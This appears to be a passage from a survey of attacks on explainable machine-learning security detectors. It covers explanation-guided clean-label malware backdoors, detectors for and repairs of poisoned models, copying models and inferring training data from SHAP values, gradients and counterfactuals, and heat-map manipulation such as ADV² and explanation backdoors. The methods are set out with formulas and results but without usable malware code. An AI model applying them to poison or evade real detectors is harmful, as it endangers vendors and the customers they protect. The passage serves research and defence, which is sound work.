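Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, 2026) retested these rules with LightGBM on a 2018 version of EMBER and on 64-bit Windows programs from a 2024 version. They kept the trigger's features fixed, varied only their values, and poisoned 1 per cent of the training data. They counted a success when the clean detector caught a triggered sample that the poisoned detector missed.

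When they added the triggers to randomly chosen benign files, attacks using the three rules from the original study succeeded 47 to 78 per cent of the time on the 2018 data but only 7 to 16 per cent on the 2024 data. The attack became much stronger when they chose benign files that resembled malware. Such files are hard to classify from their other features, so learning the trigger presumably reduces the classifier's training error more. The next table gives the results for this version, where "Poison found" is the share of poisoned files that Isolation Forest detected.

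| Rule for choosing values | Uses SHAP | Success, 2018 | Poison found, 2018 | Success, 2024 | Poison found, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinPopulation | no | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| CountAbsSHAP | yes | 98.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Combined | yes | 86.9% | 0% | 72.3% | 2.6% |
| CorrCountAbsSHAP | yes | 79.3% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
| Quantile95 | no | 93.7% | 6.3% | 92.7% | 29.1% |
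| BenignPrototype | no | 42.7% | 0% | 67.2% | 0% |

CorrCountAbsSHAP selects values that have little effect on the score and occur together in real files. Quantile95 uses the 95th-percentile value of each feature. BenignPrototype copies values from typical benign files.

On both datasets, MinPopulation did about as well as CountAbsSHAP without using SHAP to choose values. Explanations may not have helped to choose the features either. The triggers Severi and colleagues print for their tests on real programs set all 17 editable features, so there was no need to rank them. An attacker who used all 17 and chose values with MinPopulation wouldn't need an explanation. In the original defence experiments, such a trigger cut LightGBM's accuracy to 59.4 per cent, compared with 55.8 per cent for CountAbsSHAP.

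SHAP may be more useful for hiding the trigger. Isolation Forest almost never detects triggers from the Combined strategy or BenignPrototype, but the Combined trigger succeeded about twice as often on the 2018 data. On the 2024 data the difference was only five points, and success rates for both strategies varied by almost 20 points between the three runs. Quantile95 was at least as effective as the Combined strategy on both datasets, and Isolation Forest missed most of its poison. Utomo and colleagues changed feature vectors without building any programs, so they didn't test whether real files could carry these triggers.

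None of these experiments used explanations released by a vendor. The attackers computed SHAP values on the detector itself, through queries to it, or on a surrogate. Withholding the vendor's explanations, or adding noise to them as the XRand defence does, would not have stopped these attackers. Hiding the detector's scores might have hampered the query-only attacker, but the surrogate attacker doesn't need them. Released explanations could still help an attacker who has too little data for a surrogate and can make few queries, but they would need attributions for many files to choose feature values as well as features.

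### A trigger for one author's malware

In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue that explanation-guided triggers protect any malware that carries them, while a malware author only needs to protect his own. A backdoor that hides every malicious file may also change the detector more noticeably. Their attack looks for a trigger that works only in combination with traits that the malware author's programs already share.

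The attack finds this trigger by optimisation instead of using SHAP:

$$\min_m \; \lambda_1 \ell_T + \lambda_2 \ell_R + \lambda_3 \ell_B + \lambda_4 \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The trigger $m$ is a list of features to switch on. The first term, $\ell_T$, is large when the detector still flags the author's malware with the trigger added. The term $\ell_R$ is large when the trigger also hides other people's malware, and $\ell_B$ is large when it makes benign apps look malicious. The last term keeps the trigger small. Yang and colleagues gave the first term five times the weight of the second and third, so the resulting trigger can also hide some other people's malware.

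The right trigger depends on how the poisoned detector behaves, which in turn depends on the trigger, so the attack alternates between improving the trigger and retraining a local copy of the poisoned detector. At the end, the attacker discards the copy and adds the trigger to benign apps, which keep their correct labels.

The researchers tested this attack on 149,534 Android apps with a neural network that used 10,000 features. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the training set. Across ten malware families, the triggers hid 74 to 98 per cent of the chosen family's samples. They also hid 9 to 66 per cent of other malware, so the attack was quite selective for some families but hardly so for others. It was least selective for families whose common features were widespread in other malware.

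The attacker again worked from his own model and data. In tests on three malware families, the attack still hid at least 90 per cent of the target malware when his model was larger or smaller than the real detector. With a tenth of the training data, it hid 95 per cent of one family's samples, 75 per cent of another's and 49 per cent of a third's.

To produce working apps, Yang and colleagues collected code from benign apps that switches on particular features when inserted into another app. They found code for 2,171 of the 10,000 features. This took 144 hours of processing, which an attacker would only have to do once. Although the inserted code also changed other features, the triggers hid 79 to 93 per cent of the chosen malware in three families.

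### Detecting a backdoored model

Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of trigger using MNTD, which inspects the finished model instead of the training data. The defender trains thousands of small models, half clean and half with random backdoors, then trains another classifier to tell the two groups apart by their outputs on chosen queries. The researchers measured MNTD's performance by AUC, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, and is 0.5 for random guessing.

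MNTD reached an AUC of 0.919 against the Combined strategy, whose triggers were the hardest of the SHAP-guided ones to filter out. A trigger that blends in with real benign files can therefore still leave detectable traces in the model. Against the selective triggers, MNTD's AUC never exceeded 0.557 in the main tests.

These two figures are hard to compare directly because the SHAP-guided attack poisoned 4 per cent of the training data for a tree-based detector of Windows malware, while the selective attack poisoned 0.1 to 0.2 per cent for a neural network that detected Android malware. A smaller amount of poison might be harder to notice whatever the trigger. Yang and colleagues provide a closer comparison with an ordinary backdoor, which they planted in the Android detector to protect all malware. MNTD reached an AUC of 0.960 against it, though the defender had some knowledge of which features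 to suspect.

That ordinary backdoor also shows that an attacker may need little knowledge. Its trigger was the 10 to 20 features that a linear classifier associated most strongly with benign apps, and it succeeded 99.98 per cent of the time in feature space. The classifier's weights are a simple form of explanation, but the attacker can get them by training a surrogate.

### Later defences

The attacker's reliance on important features can also help the defender. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) uses a decision tree to find the most important features, then groups the benign-labelled training data by those features alone. Poisoned samples share the trigger's values, so they should fall into a few small groups.

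The defender assumes that the largest group is clean and trains a model on it and all the malware, which a clean-label attacker can't have poisoned. He then adds the groups that the model classifies best, retrains, and repeats. The model tends to fit poisoned groups badly, so they are usually left until last. After accepting 80 per cent of the groups, he either discards the rest or replaces the values of their important features with values from accepted samples. The method doesn't need data already known to be clean, which is expensive to get in security because experts have to check it.

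The researchers tested the method on recorded botnet traffic, meaning traffic from machines under an attacker's remote control. With a tree-based detector, discarding the suspicious groups reduced the attack's success rate to between 0 and 6.5 per cent. Replacing values reduced it to between 0 and 11 per cent, but generally caused fewer false alarms. A second trigger, built to resemble ordinary traffic, got more poisoned data past the filter but was less effective, the same compromise between strength and disguise as in the malware experiments.

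A company that buys a trained detector can't filter the data it was trained on. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to repair a poisoned neural network with a small set of clean files. They train a second network on the clean files so that its internal activity resembles the suspect network's, and treat the parts that change most during this training as likely carriers of the backdoor. They then add noise to the suspect network and retrain it on the clean files, periodically reversing the updates to the suspicious parts.

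On EMBER, the repair lowered the success rate of the Combined attack from about 99 per cent to between 15 and 18 per cent, while five simpler retraining methods left it at 99 per cent or more. The repair lowered the success rate of the selective Android attack to between 1 and 13 per cent, and some of the simpler methods also worked when the poisoning rate was 2 per cent or higher. So the selective trigger was harder to detect with MNTD but easier to remove. But Nguyen and colleagues poisoned at least 0.5 per cent of the training data, at least five times the rate in most of the original selective attacks.

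The repair lowered accuracy on ordinary EMBER files from about 99 to 96.5 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the loss to benign files that the repaired network misclassifies as malicious. Half of the test files are benign, so this would mean about 5 more false alarms for every 100 benign files. The original EmberNN had fewer than one per 100, and few vendors could accept such an increase.

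They also report that a network trained on clean data missed up to 90 per cent of the malware carrying the SHAP-guided trigger. In that case the trigger was mostly working as an adversarial example, and the attacker had little need for poisoning. This can't be true of all such triggers, since the Combined trigger with 17 editable features fooled even a poisoned EmberNN only about 15 per cent of the time. But Severi and colleagues checked only that the clean detector recognised the malware before they added the trigger, so their success rates may include some ordinary evasion.

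The repaired network misses far less triggered malware than a network that was never poisoned, so the repair must do more than remove a backdoor. It probably makes the detector stricter in general, which would also explain the false alarms. The selective Android trigger is different because a clean detector catches almost all the malware that carries it.

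## Whether explanations leak the model and its data

Evasion and poisoning aim to make a detector wrong, but an explanation can also disclose what the vendor or a customer wants to keep private: the model, its training records, or the file or flow being explained. The vendor owns the model, but some of the training files may come from customers, and the explained file may come from a customer whose data the vendor never used for training. An explanation can expose one of the three while revealing almost nothing about the others.

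### Copying the toy detector

In a linear model, the SHAP attribution of feature $i$ is $\phi_i(x) = w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ its average. An attacker who submits a file knows $x_i$ but not the weight or the average, so a single explanation leaves him with two unknowns per feature. A second file with the opposite features solves this, because subtraction cancels the averages:

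$$\phi_i(x) - \phi_i(x') = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

The toy detector gives the malicious sample (1,1,0,1) the attributions from earlier sections. The attacker then submits a harmless file with the features (0,0,1,0).

| Feature | Attribution, (1,1,0,1) | Attribution, (0,0,1,0) | Difference | Weight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | −0.4 | 2.0 | +2.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.9 | −0.6 | 1.5 | +1.5 | 0.4 |
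| C | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |

C's weight is negative because the sample lacks C and the second file has it. Each average follows from $\mu_i = x_i - \phi_i/w_i$. The weights multiplied by the averages add up to 0.75, so a base value of −0.75 means the bias is −1.5. The attacker has an exact copy of the detector after two submissions, whereas he would have needed five with only the logits.

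Hiding the base value doesn't help much. If the service returns the logit, he can subtract the attributions from it to get the base value. If it returns only labels and attributions, he still has the weights and only has to find the threshold. The 16 possible files have 11 different weighted sums. His two files happen to have the highest and lowest sums, so a binary search finds the threshold in at most four more submissions.

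A linear detector with thousands of features is in principle no harder to copy than one with a few, but an attacker needs files that differ in every feature he wants to learn about. To evade the detector, he can learn about only the features he can edit.

One counterfactual could reveal even more if the toy features can take any value. The nearest point on the boundary is then (0.33, 0.5, 0.33, 0.83). Subtracting the original sample gives (−0.67, −0.5, 0.33, −0.17), which is the weights multiplied by −1/3. The boundary passes through that point at right angles to this direction, so he knows where all of it lies. With yes/no features, he learns only that dropping A and B together is enough to change the classification.

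### Why the method fails on larger models

The subtraction works because a feature in a linear model has the same effect in every file. It can fail when features interact, as they do in the two small detectors from an earlier section. One adds 2 to the score if a file contains E, F or both, and the other adds 2 only if it contains both. With an empty file as the baseline, each feature gets an attribution of 1 from either detector in a file that contains both. An attacker who subtracts the empty file's attributions, which are all zero, concludes that each feature has a weight of 1. His copy then predicts a score of 1 for a file with only E, but the real scores are 2 from the first detector and 0 from the second. To tell the detectors apart, he has to submit a file with only one of the features, and the number of combinations he might have to test doubles with each additional interacting feature.

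A neural network also has far more parameters than one explanation has numbers. Mangiacapre and colleagues' traffic detector has about 540,000 parameters and 60 inputs. If each explanation gives one number per input, an attacker would need roughly 9,000 explanations to have as many numbers as parameters. The attacker may not need the exact parameters, though, since a model that usually gives the same answers is enough for most purposes.

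Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, showed that some neural networks can still be copied exactly from their gradients. Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i^{\top} x,\, 0)$$

Each of the $h$ hidden units is either on or off for a given input. As long as no unit switches, the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient stays the same. When unit $i$ switches, the gradient changes by exactly $w_iA_i$, up to a sign. The attacker moves along a random line through the input space, uses binary search to find each place where the gradient jumps, records the jump, and then solves linear equations to recover the signs. The number of queries grows roughly as $h \log h$, regardless of the number of inputs to the network. Without gradients, an attacker needs more queries by a factor of about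 the number of inputs. The proof requires the units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs.

For other networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the target's gradients as well as its predictions. The earlier result, in which 10 gradient queries were as useful as 1,000 labels on MNIST handwritten digits, came from a small convolutional network. Copying a network of the same design trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000 labels. For the larger VGG11 and ResNet-18 networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. When the researchers tried to copy VGG11 with a ResNet-18, gradients helped very little. The saving therefore shrinks as the target becomes more complex, and it can nearly disappear when the attacker guesses the wrong design.

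### Copying a model without any data

An attacker who wants to copy a model usually needs realistic inputs to send it. Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara (2021), in *MEGEX*, studied one who has none and trains a second network, the generator, to invent them. The generator looks for inputs on which the copy and the target disagree, since the copy can learn most from those. To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement $L$ changes with the input:

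$$\nabla_x L = \nabla_x f \cdot \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f} + \nabla_x \hat{f} \cdot \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat{f}}$$

Here $f$ is the target, $\hat{f}$ is the copy, and $\ell$ measures how far apart their outputs are. The attacker can calculate everything except $\nabla_x f$, the target's gradient. Without explanations, he estimates this gradient by changing the input slightly and querying again. A service that explains its verdicts with gradients gives it to him directly.

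After 20 million queries, the copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 92.3 per cent accuracy with explanations and 80.6 per cent without. A later version of the study, which Oksuz and colleagues cite, reports that explanations reduced the queries needed for about 81 per cent accuracy from 20 million to 2.5 million. Skipping gradient estimation saves only a seventh of the queries in each round, so most of the gain must come from having the exact gradient instead of a noisy estimate.

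Even 2.5 million queries would be a lot of uploads to a malware scanner, and the attacker would still have to build real files from the feature vectors the generator invents. The attack may also take more queries than reported. Miura and colleagues restarted any run in which the copy was still below 40 per cent accuracy after 10 million queries, and an attacker's total would include the queries from those failed runs.

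### Copies from counterfactuals

Counterfactuals help an attacker train a copy of the model because each one is an extra labelled example from the other side of the decision boundary. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, measured fidelity, the share of test records on which the copy agrees with the target. One of their targets was a neural network trained on Adult, a census dataset, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

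| What the attacker knows about the data | Fidelity, 100 queries | Fidelity, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Has records from the same source | 89% | 94–95% |
| Knows how each feature is distributed on its own | 86% | 93–94% |
| Nothing | 82% | 84–86% |

A copy trained on 8,059 labels without counterfactuals had a fidelity of only 81 per cent, although this attacker had real records. The researchers conclude that counterfactuals beat labels even when the attacker knows nothing about the data. But the label-only copy classified 76.06 per cent of people correctly, which is almost exactly the share of people in Adult who earn $50,000 or less. It seems to have put everyone in that group. The label-only copy for a credit dataset was right 77.86 per cent of the time, and about 78 per cent of the customers in that dataset did not default. If both copies gave everyone the same answer, they are weak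 evidence of what a copy can learn from thousands of labels, and an attacker who knows nothing about Adult gains only three to five points over a constant answer.

The third dataset, COMPAS, records whether criminal defendants reoffended and allows a fairer comparison. When the attacker didn't know the target's design, 1,192 labels gave a fidelity of 85 per cent, and 1,000 queries with counterfactuals gave 92 to 93 per cent. Counterfactuals clearly helped, but the copy made from labels alone was already useful.

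An attacker can exactly copy a model built from decision trees. The attack in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) starts with the whole input space as one box and requests the counterfactual nearest to its centre. In the paper's two-feature example, the centre is (0.5, 0.5) and the counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4), so the model's output must change where the second feature equals 0.4. The attack cuts the box there and repeats the procedure in both halves. When a box contains no counterfactual, the model's output is the same everywhere inside it, and that part of the copy is finished.

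This requires an unusually flexible service that returns the nearest counterfactual without error, restricts its search to any box the attacker chooses, and reports when that box contains no counterfactual. Letting users hold a few features fixed, as in the earlier discussion of actionability, isn't enough.

The number of queries can also grow very quickly. From the bounds that Khouna and colleagues prove, the worst case works out at

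$$2\prod_{i}(s_i + 1) - 1$$

where $s_i$ is the number of different values at which the model splits feature $i$. For the toy detector this is 31 queries, although it has only 16 possible inputs. For forty yes/no features it is about two trillion. Typical cases are much easier, and the attack copied single trees with orders of magnitude fewer queries than an older exact method. But the datasets had between 5 and 43 features, and the researchers tested forests of many trees only on COMPAS, which had five. Nobody should assume from this that a tree-based malware detector with 2,351 features is equally exposed.

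They also found that the older attacks, which train a copy on counterfactuals, did better with DiCE than with perfect nearest counterfactuals. DiCE's counterfactuals were more varied and didn't all lie right next to the decision boundary. So a vendor can't rely on imprecise counterfactuals to protect its model.

### Attributions as a guide to queries

*AUTOLYCUS* (2023), by the same three researchers as the 2026 survey, uses LIME and SHAP to decide which features to vary in the next query, then trains a copy of the model on the results. The attack needs only a label and an explanation from each query. It produced copies similar to their targets on six datasets, with as few as 100 queries for a logistic regression model of breast cancer data. It needed fewer queries to make an approximate copy than the best exact attacks need to make an exact one. Noise in the explanations or the training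 data didn't stop it.

According to the survey, the attack didn't work on images, where the importance of one pixel reveals little, and it needed more data and more varied starting points for complex trees. Malware detectors that read raw bytes are similar to image classifiers, since a single byte usually means little. Detectors that use permissions or protocol fields look more exposed.

### What a copy would give an attacker

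A competitor might copy a detector to avoid the cost of building one, but an attacker mainly wants a copy so he can test files in private. Average fidelity is a poor measure of its usefulness to him. If 95 per cent of ordinary files are benign, a copy that labels every file benign has a fidelity of 95 per cent but is useless. He needs a copy that agrees with the target on altered malware close to the decision boundary, and none of these studies tested for that on a security detector.

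He can also train one without explanations, as the Kaspersky researchers did from labels and the Proof Pudding researchers did from scores.

### Finding out what the vendor trained on

Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to make more confident predictions on records they were trained on, especially if they have overfitted, that is, learned details of those records that don't hold for new ones. Explanations can reveal this confidence. According to Oksuz and colleagues, *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2021) found that the variance of a gradient explanation's values can distinguish training records from others. Using the entire explanation worked slightly better. Integrated Gradients generally leaked less than raw gradients.

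The toy detector shows where such a signal comes from. The gradient of its malicious probability $p$ is its weights multiplied by $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 on the boundary but only 0.07 for the malicious sample, where $p$ is 0.92. A small gradient therefore indicates a confident prediction, which is weak evidence that the model trained on the record. But an attacker who can see $p$ can calculate the factor, and the gradient of the logit is the same for every file, so on this detector neither gradient reveals more about membership than the score does.

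Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2023), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, instead based their attack on the distance between a record and its counterfactual. Their best result reported in the survey came from HELOC, a dataset of applications for home-equity credit, with counterfactuals from C-CHVAE. The attack identified 5.13 per cent of training records while misidentifying 1 per cent of other records as training records. Guessing would have identified 1 per cent of training records. In several tests on two other datasets, the attack did little better than guessing.

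The share of accusations that are correct depends on how many of the candidates were in the training data. For the HELOC attack, about 84 per cent would be correct if half the candidates were in the training data, but about 36 per cent if a tenth were. An attacker with a list of files and no other information could rarely be confident about any particular file.

Liu and colleagues report stronger results. Their attack uses explanations to choose which pixels of an image to alter, then measures how fast the model's confidence falls. In a representative test on photographs, it identified 2.2 to 3.7 per cent of training records at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, which is 22 to 37 times as many as guessing would. Explanations account for only part of this leakage, since the version of the attack without them also did well. A 2026 preprint by Ezzeddine and colleagues gives a more direct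 comparison. On recordings of brain activity, counterfactuals raised attack accuracy from 58 to 77 per cent.

Some explanations disclose training data directly. *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy* (Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues, 2026) tests seven explanation methods that can include actual values from the training data in their output. One shows the most similar training records, and another is DiCE, set to return only counterfactuals that are real training records. All seven allowed membership inference, and four allowed the attacker to extract training data. The researchers chose the methods because they release such values, so the result is not surprising and doesn't show that other methods are unsafe. It matters for malware tools that explain a verdict by showing similar samples, because one of those samples could be a customer's file.

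The averages in a SHAP explanation can also reveal what a reference file contains. Suppose the toy detector's averages come from ten reference files and the vendor adds an eleventh from a customer. The averages change from 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.27, 0.36, 0.55 and 0.45. An attacker who repeats the two-file calculation sees that A and C have risen and that B and D have fallen, so the new file has A and C but not B or D. The attacker would need to know that the vendor had added only one file. With 100 reference files, each average would still move by up to about 0.01, which is visible if the service prints enough digits.

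Membership in a security vendor's training set often isn't much of a secret, because anyone could guess that vendors train on files from public threat feeds. The exceptions are files that few people have. Learning that the vendor trained on a company's internal program could reveal that the company is a customer, and an attacker might want to know whether the vendor already has his unreleased malware. Oksuz and colleagues report that unusual records are repeatedly the most exposed, so the leak could be serious for these files even if it is low on average. To test for membership, though, the attacker must already have the file, or at least its features.

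Customers who forbid a vendor to train on their files could use the same attack to check whether it complied. *A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Model Explanations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) points out that techniques for exposing training data could also detect its unauthorised use. However, an attack that recognises 5 per cent of training records would miss most violations.

### Reconstructing the explained file

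A copied linear detector lets the attacker read other people's explanations. Suppose he obtains an incident report that lists the attributions −0.4, 0.9, 0.5 and −0.25 but says nothing else about the file. He knows the weights and averages, so he can reverse the formula:

$$x_i = \mu_i + \phi_i / w_i$$

The answer is (0,1,0,0), a file with B and none of the other features. He doesn't need the exact numbers, because each yes/no feature has only two possible attributions, one positive and one negative. A chart with a red or blue bar for every feature would give him the same answer.

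Toma and Kikuchi (2024) proved that exact Shapley values allow perfect reconstruction of the input to a linear regression model. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, attacked nonlinear models as well. Their attacker sends his own records to the service to learn how features relate to Shapley values, then applies this to another customer's report. Oksuz and colleagues say that neural networks were generally the most vulnerable of the four kinds of model tested, and that the attack recovered important features more reliably than unimportant ones. The victim's record need not have been in the training data, so measures that stop a model from memorising its training records don't address this leak.

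Leaving a sensitive feature out of the model may not keep it private. Duddu and Boutet (2022) inferred attributes such as race and sex from explanations, even for models that never received those attributes, because other features were correlated with them. On their data, explanations alone revealed more about these attributes than predictions alone.

How serious this is for an incident report depends on what the detector's features mean. The features of a network flow, such as its duration and the number of bytes sent, are facts about the customer's traffic. Recovering them could show an attacker when someone moved a large amount of data, although he would still need to know whose flow it was. If a Windows program is described mostly by hashed features, an attacker couldn't rebuild the program even from a perfect reconstruction of those features, but he could recognise a file he already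 had by comparing feature vectors.

Emails are more sensitive, and extracting their contents from an explanation takes less mathematics. An explanation that highlights the words behind a phishing verdict shows part of the message to everyone who opens the report. Even if an analyst removes the sender and recipient, the highlighted words may be enough to identify a deal or a medical problem. A vendor should probably worry about such direct disclosures before Shapley inversion, which requires access to the same model for practice and numerical attributions for many features, when most reports list only a few.

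### How much of the evidence concerns security

The 2026 survey's tables mark only one of its 25 studies, by Kuppa and Le-Khac, as having a security setting. Oksuz and colleagues say that counterfactuals in that study helped attackers copy gradient-boosted trees and neural networks better than they could with predictions alone, and also supported membership inference. The study's membership tests predate the current practice of reporting how many records an attack identifies at a very low false-positive rate. Most of the other evidence comes from photographs and tabular data on people's income, credit or criminal records.

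Security detectors differ from those models in ways that could make leaks smaller or larger. Vendors train on millions of files, which should reduce overfitting and make the average training record harder to recognise. But many of those files are near-duplicates from the same malware family, so an attack might identify the family without showing that the vendor had a particular file. Thousands of interacting features make exact copying harder, but a simple linear detector with full SHAP output could be as easy to copy as the toy one. Attackers also have to submit real files, so they can't freely choose the feature vectors that an extraction algorithm needs.

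Existing attacks would be enough to test this. A researcher could train a detector on EMBER, give one attacker labels and another labels with attributions, and limit both to the same number of working files. The leak of the model could be measured by how often each attacker's copy agrees with the detector on altered malware. Rare programs held out of training would provide the comparison for membership inference.

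## Inputs and models built to produce false explanations

Attackers who use explanations to evade or copy a detector need them to be accurate, but other attackers want the explanations to be wrong. An analyst may dismiss an alert if its explanation shows only harmless features, and an auditor may approve a detector that seems to ignore a feature it relies on. An explanation-aware attack controls what the explanation shows, with or without changing the detector's verdict.

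### Sorting the attacks

Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, sort these attacks by what the attacker alters and what he wants to achieve. He may alter a single input, the model, or the whole system that produces verdicts and explanations. In his doctoral thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, Noppel (2026) adds the training data to this list. The attacker's aim can take three forms:

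| Name | Verdict | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-preserving | changes | stays the same | Malware passes, but its explanation still lists malicious features |
| Prediction-preserving | stays the same | changes | The detector flags malware but lists harmless features |
| Dual | changes | changes | Malware passes, and its explanation lists harmless features |

An attacker who controls the whole system has the easiest task. He can take the verdict from one model and the explanation from another, which lets him choose every explanation without changing any verdict. An attacker with less control has to find an input or a model that produces both the verdict and the explanation he wants.

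### Why one input can satisfy both aims

To find an adversarial example, an attacker looks for a small change that produces the verdict he wants. To control the explanation as well, he adds a term to the problem:

$$\min_{x'}\;\ell_{\text{verdict}}\bigl(f(x'),y'\bigr)+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{expl}}\bigl(g(x'),m\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x')\le\varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the altered one, $f$ the classifier and $g$ the explainer. The first term measures how far the classifier's output is from the chosen verdict $y'$, and the second how far the explanation is from the chosen explanation $m$. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two, and the limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small.

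The two terms are compatible because an explanation describes only part of what a classifier does, so the verdict can change while the explanation stays the same. The gradient of the toy detector's logit is an extreme case, because it is the same list of weights for every file. When the attacker changes the malicious sample (1,1,0,1) to (1,0,1,0) to get it past the detector, this explanation doesn't change.

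SHAP would reveal the change. B's attribution falls from 0.9 to −0.6, C's from 0.5 to −0.5, and D's from 0.25 to −0.25. The three falls add up to 3.0, which is exactly how far the logit drops. More generally, if the attributions add up to the score minus a fixed base value, then

$$|f(x')-f(x)|\;\le\;\sum_i|\phi_i(x')-\phi_i(x)|$$

so a large change in the score requires a large total change in the attributions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) derive a similar limit for Integrated Gradients in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, and point out that an attack can still succeed within it. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 attributions. Even if the probability of a class rises from 0 to 1, an average change of 0.00002 per pixel is enough, and nobody would see that on a heat map. A detector with a few dozen features gives the attacker much less room.

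### ADV² on photographs

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack, ADV², on two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. For each classifier, they used 1,000 photographs it had labelled correctly. The attacker had full access to the classifier and the explainer, and tried to make the classifier assign each photograph to a randomly chosen wrong class without changing the heat map.

The researchers attacked four explainers. GRAD is the gradient map described earlier. CAM combines the activations in the network's last convolutional layer. MASK searches for a small region whose replacement with noise lowers the probability of the predicted class. RTS is a separate network trained to produce a heat map in one pass. Each explainer needed its own version of the attack. With GRAD, for example, the attacker has to know how the gradient changes with the image, but in these networks that second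 derivative is zero almost everywhere. The researchers therefore replaced part of the network with a smooth approximation during the search.

The classifier chose the attacker's class for 96 to 100 per cent of the photographs, compared with 100 per cent for an ordinary PGD attack. These rates count only the verdict. Zhang and colleagues measured the explanations separately. On average, the heat maps were at least 60 per cent closer to the originals than with PGD, and the highlighted regions overlapped the original ones by more than half. Many individual matches could still be poor, so both parts of the attack may have worked on a smaller share of the photographs.

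A harder test replaced the original heat map as the target with a rectangle or circle placed at random on the photograph. ResNet-50 still chose the attacker's class at least 99 per cent of the time. The table gives the resulting heat map's average distance from the target and from the original heat map, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Explainer | Distance from the original map | Distance from the random target |
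|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| MASK | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| RTS | 0.49 | 0.07 |

The attack brought the CAM and RTS maps close to the target but was much less effective on GRAD's map. In another test, the target was the heat map of a photograph from an unrelated class, and the classifier assigned the attacker's class every time. The attacker could choose the predicted class and the explanation almost independently. Zhang and colleagues call this the prediction-interpretation gap and suggest it arises because each explainer captures only one aspect of the classifier.

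If they are right, an image built to fool one explainer should often fail against another, and they found roughly this. Images built against MASK moved MASK's map by 0.09 but moved RTS's map by 0.74, over three times as far as PGD did. A defender could therefore compare several explainers, though Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker could search for an image that fools all of them. On network traffic, El-Mahmoud and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP could disagree about the same detector with no attacker present, so disagreement alone would be a poor sign of an attack.

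Their other proposed defence, adversarial interpretation distillation, trains the explainer on ADV² images to produce heat maps that differ from those of the original images. When they tried this on RTS, the maps of attacked images looked clearly different from those of the originals, while the maps of ordinary images hardly changed. The defence suits only explainers that can be trained, which excludes GRAD.

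### An attempt on security data

Photographs suit this attack because an attacker can change every pixel slightly without anyone noticing. Kuppa and Le-Khac published a version for security classifiers in 2020 that doesn't require access to the model's internals. Mia and Pritom (2025) describe and test it in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, a study of six explanation-aware attacks. The attacker uses a small dataset to learn what ordinary inputs and their explanations look like, then searches for a few changes that move the explanation towards a chosen target while keeping the input realistic. The attack has two variants, one that also changes the classifier's verdict and one that preserves it.

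Kuppa and Le-Khac reported a success rate of at least 97.5 per cent for the verdict-preserving variant on 1,000 samples from the Drebin malware dataset. Mia and Pritom could barely reproduce the attack. They tried 50 samples from each of four datasets and succeeded on 8 per cent of the online shop samples and none of the phishing, malware or network intrusion samples. The malware run took 22 hours. In the one success they illustrate, the feature rankings before and after the attack were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.975. The altered input also had a domain name with a fractional number of characters.

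The code for the original attack was not released, so Mia and Pritom had to rebuild it, and a mistake or poorly chosen settings could explain some of the difference. They also used different datasets. A success rate that falls from 97.5 per cent to almost nothing is weak support for the claim that outsiders can forge a security detector's explanations, though the failed replication doesn't refute the original result.

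### Backdoors that choose the explanation

An attacker who can alter the model doesn't need to search for a new change to each file. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, train a classifier to give a false explanation whenever an input carries a trigger. They start with a working model and continue its training with the loss

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{CE}(x,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{dsim}\bigl(h(x),\,r_x\bigr)$$

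The first term penalises wrong verdicts, and the second penalises the difference between the model's explanation $h(x)$ and a target $r_x$. For ordinary inputs, the target is the original model's explanation, so the model seems unchanged. For inputs with the trigger, the attacker chooses the target and can also change the label $y$.

In tests on small photographs, the researchers first made a trigger change only the explanation. One model could hold four triggers, each with its own false explanation. They then made the trigger change the verdict too, and either replaced the image's original explanation or kept it. When they kept it, at least 99.8 per cent of the images with the trigger received the attacker's label, and the heat maps no longer highlighted the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed within about a percentage point of the original 91.9 per cent.

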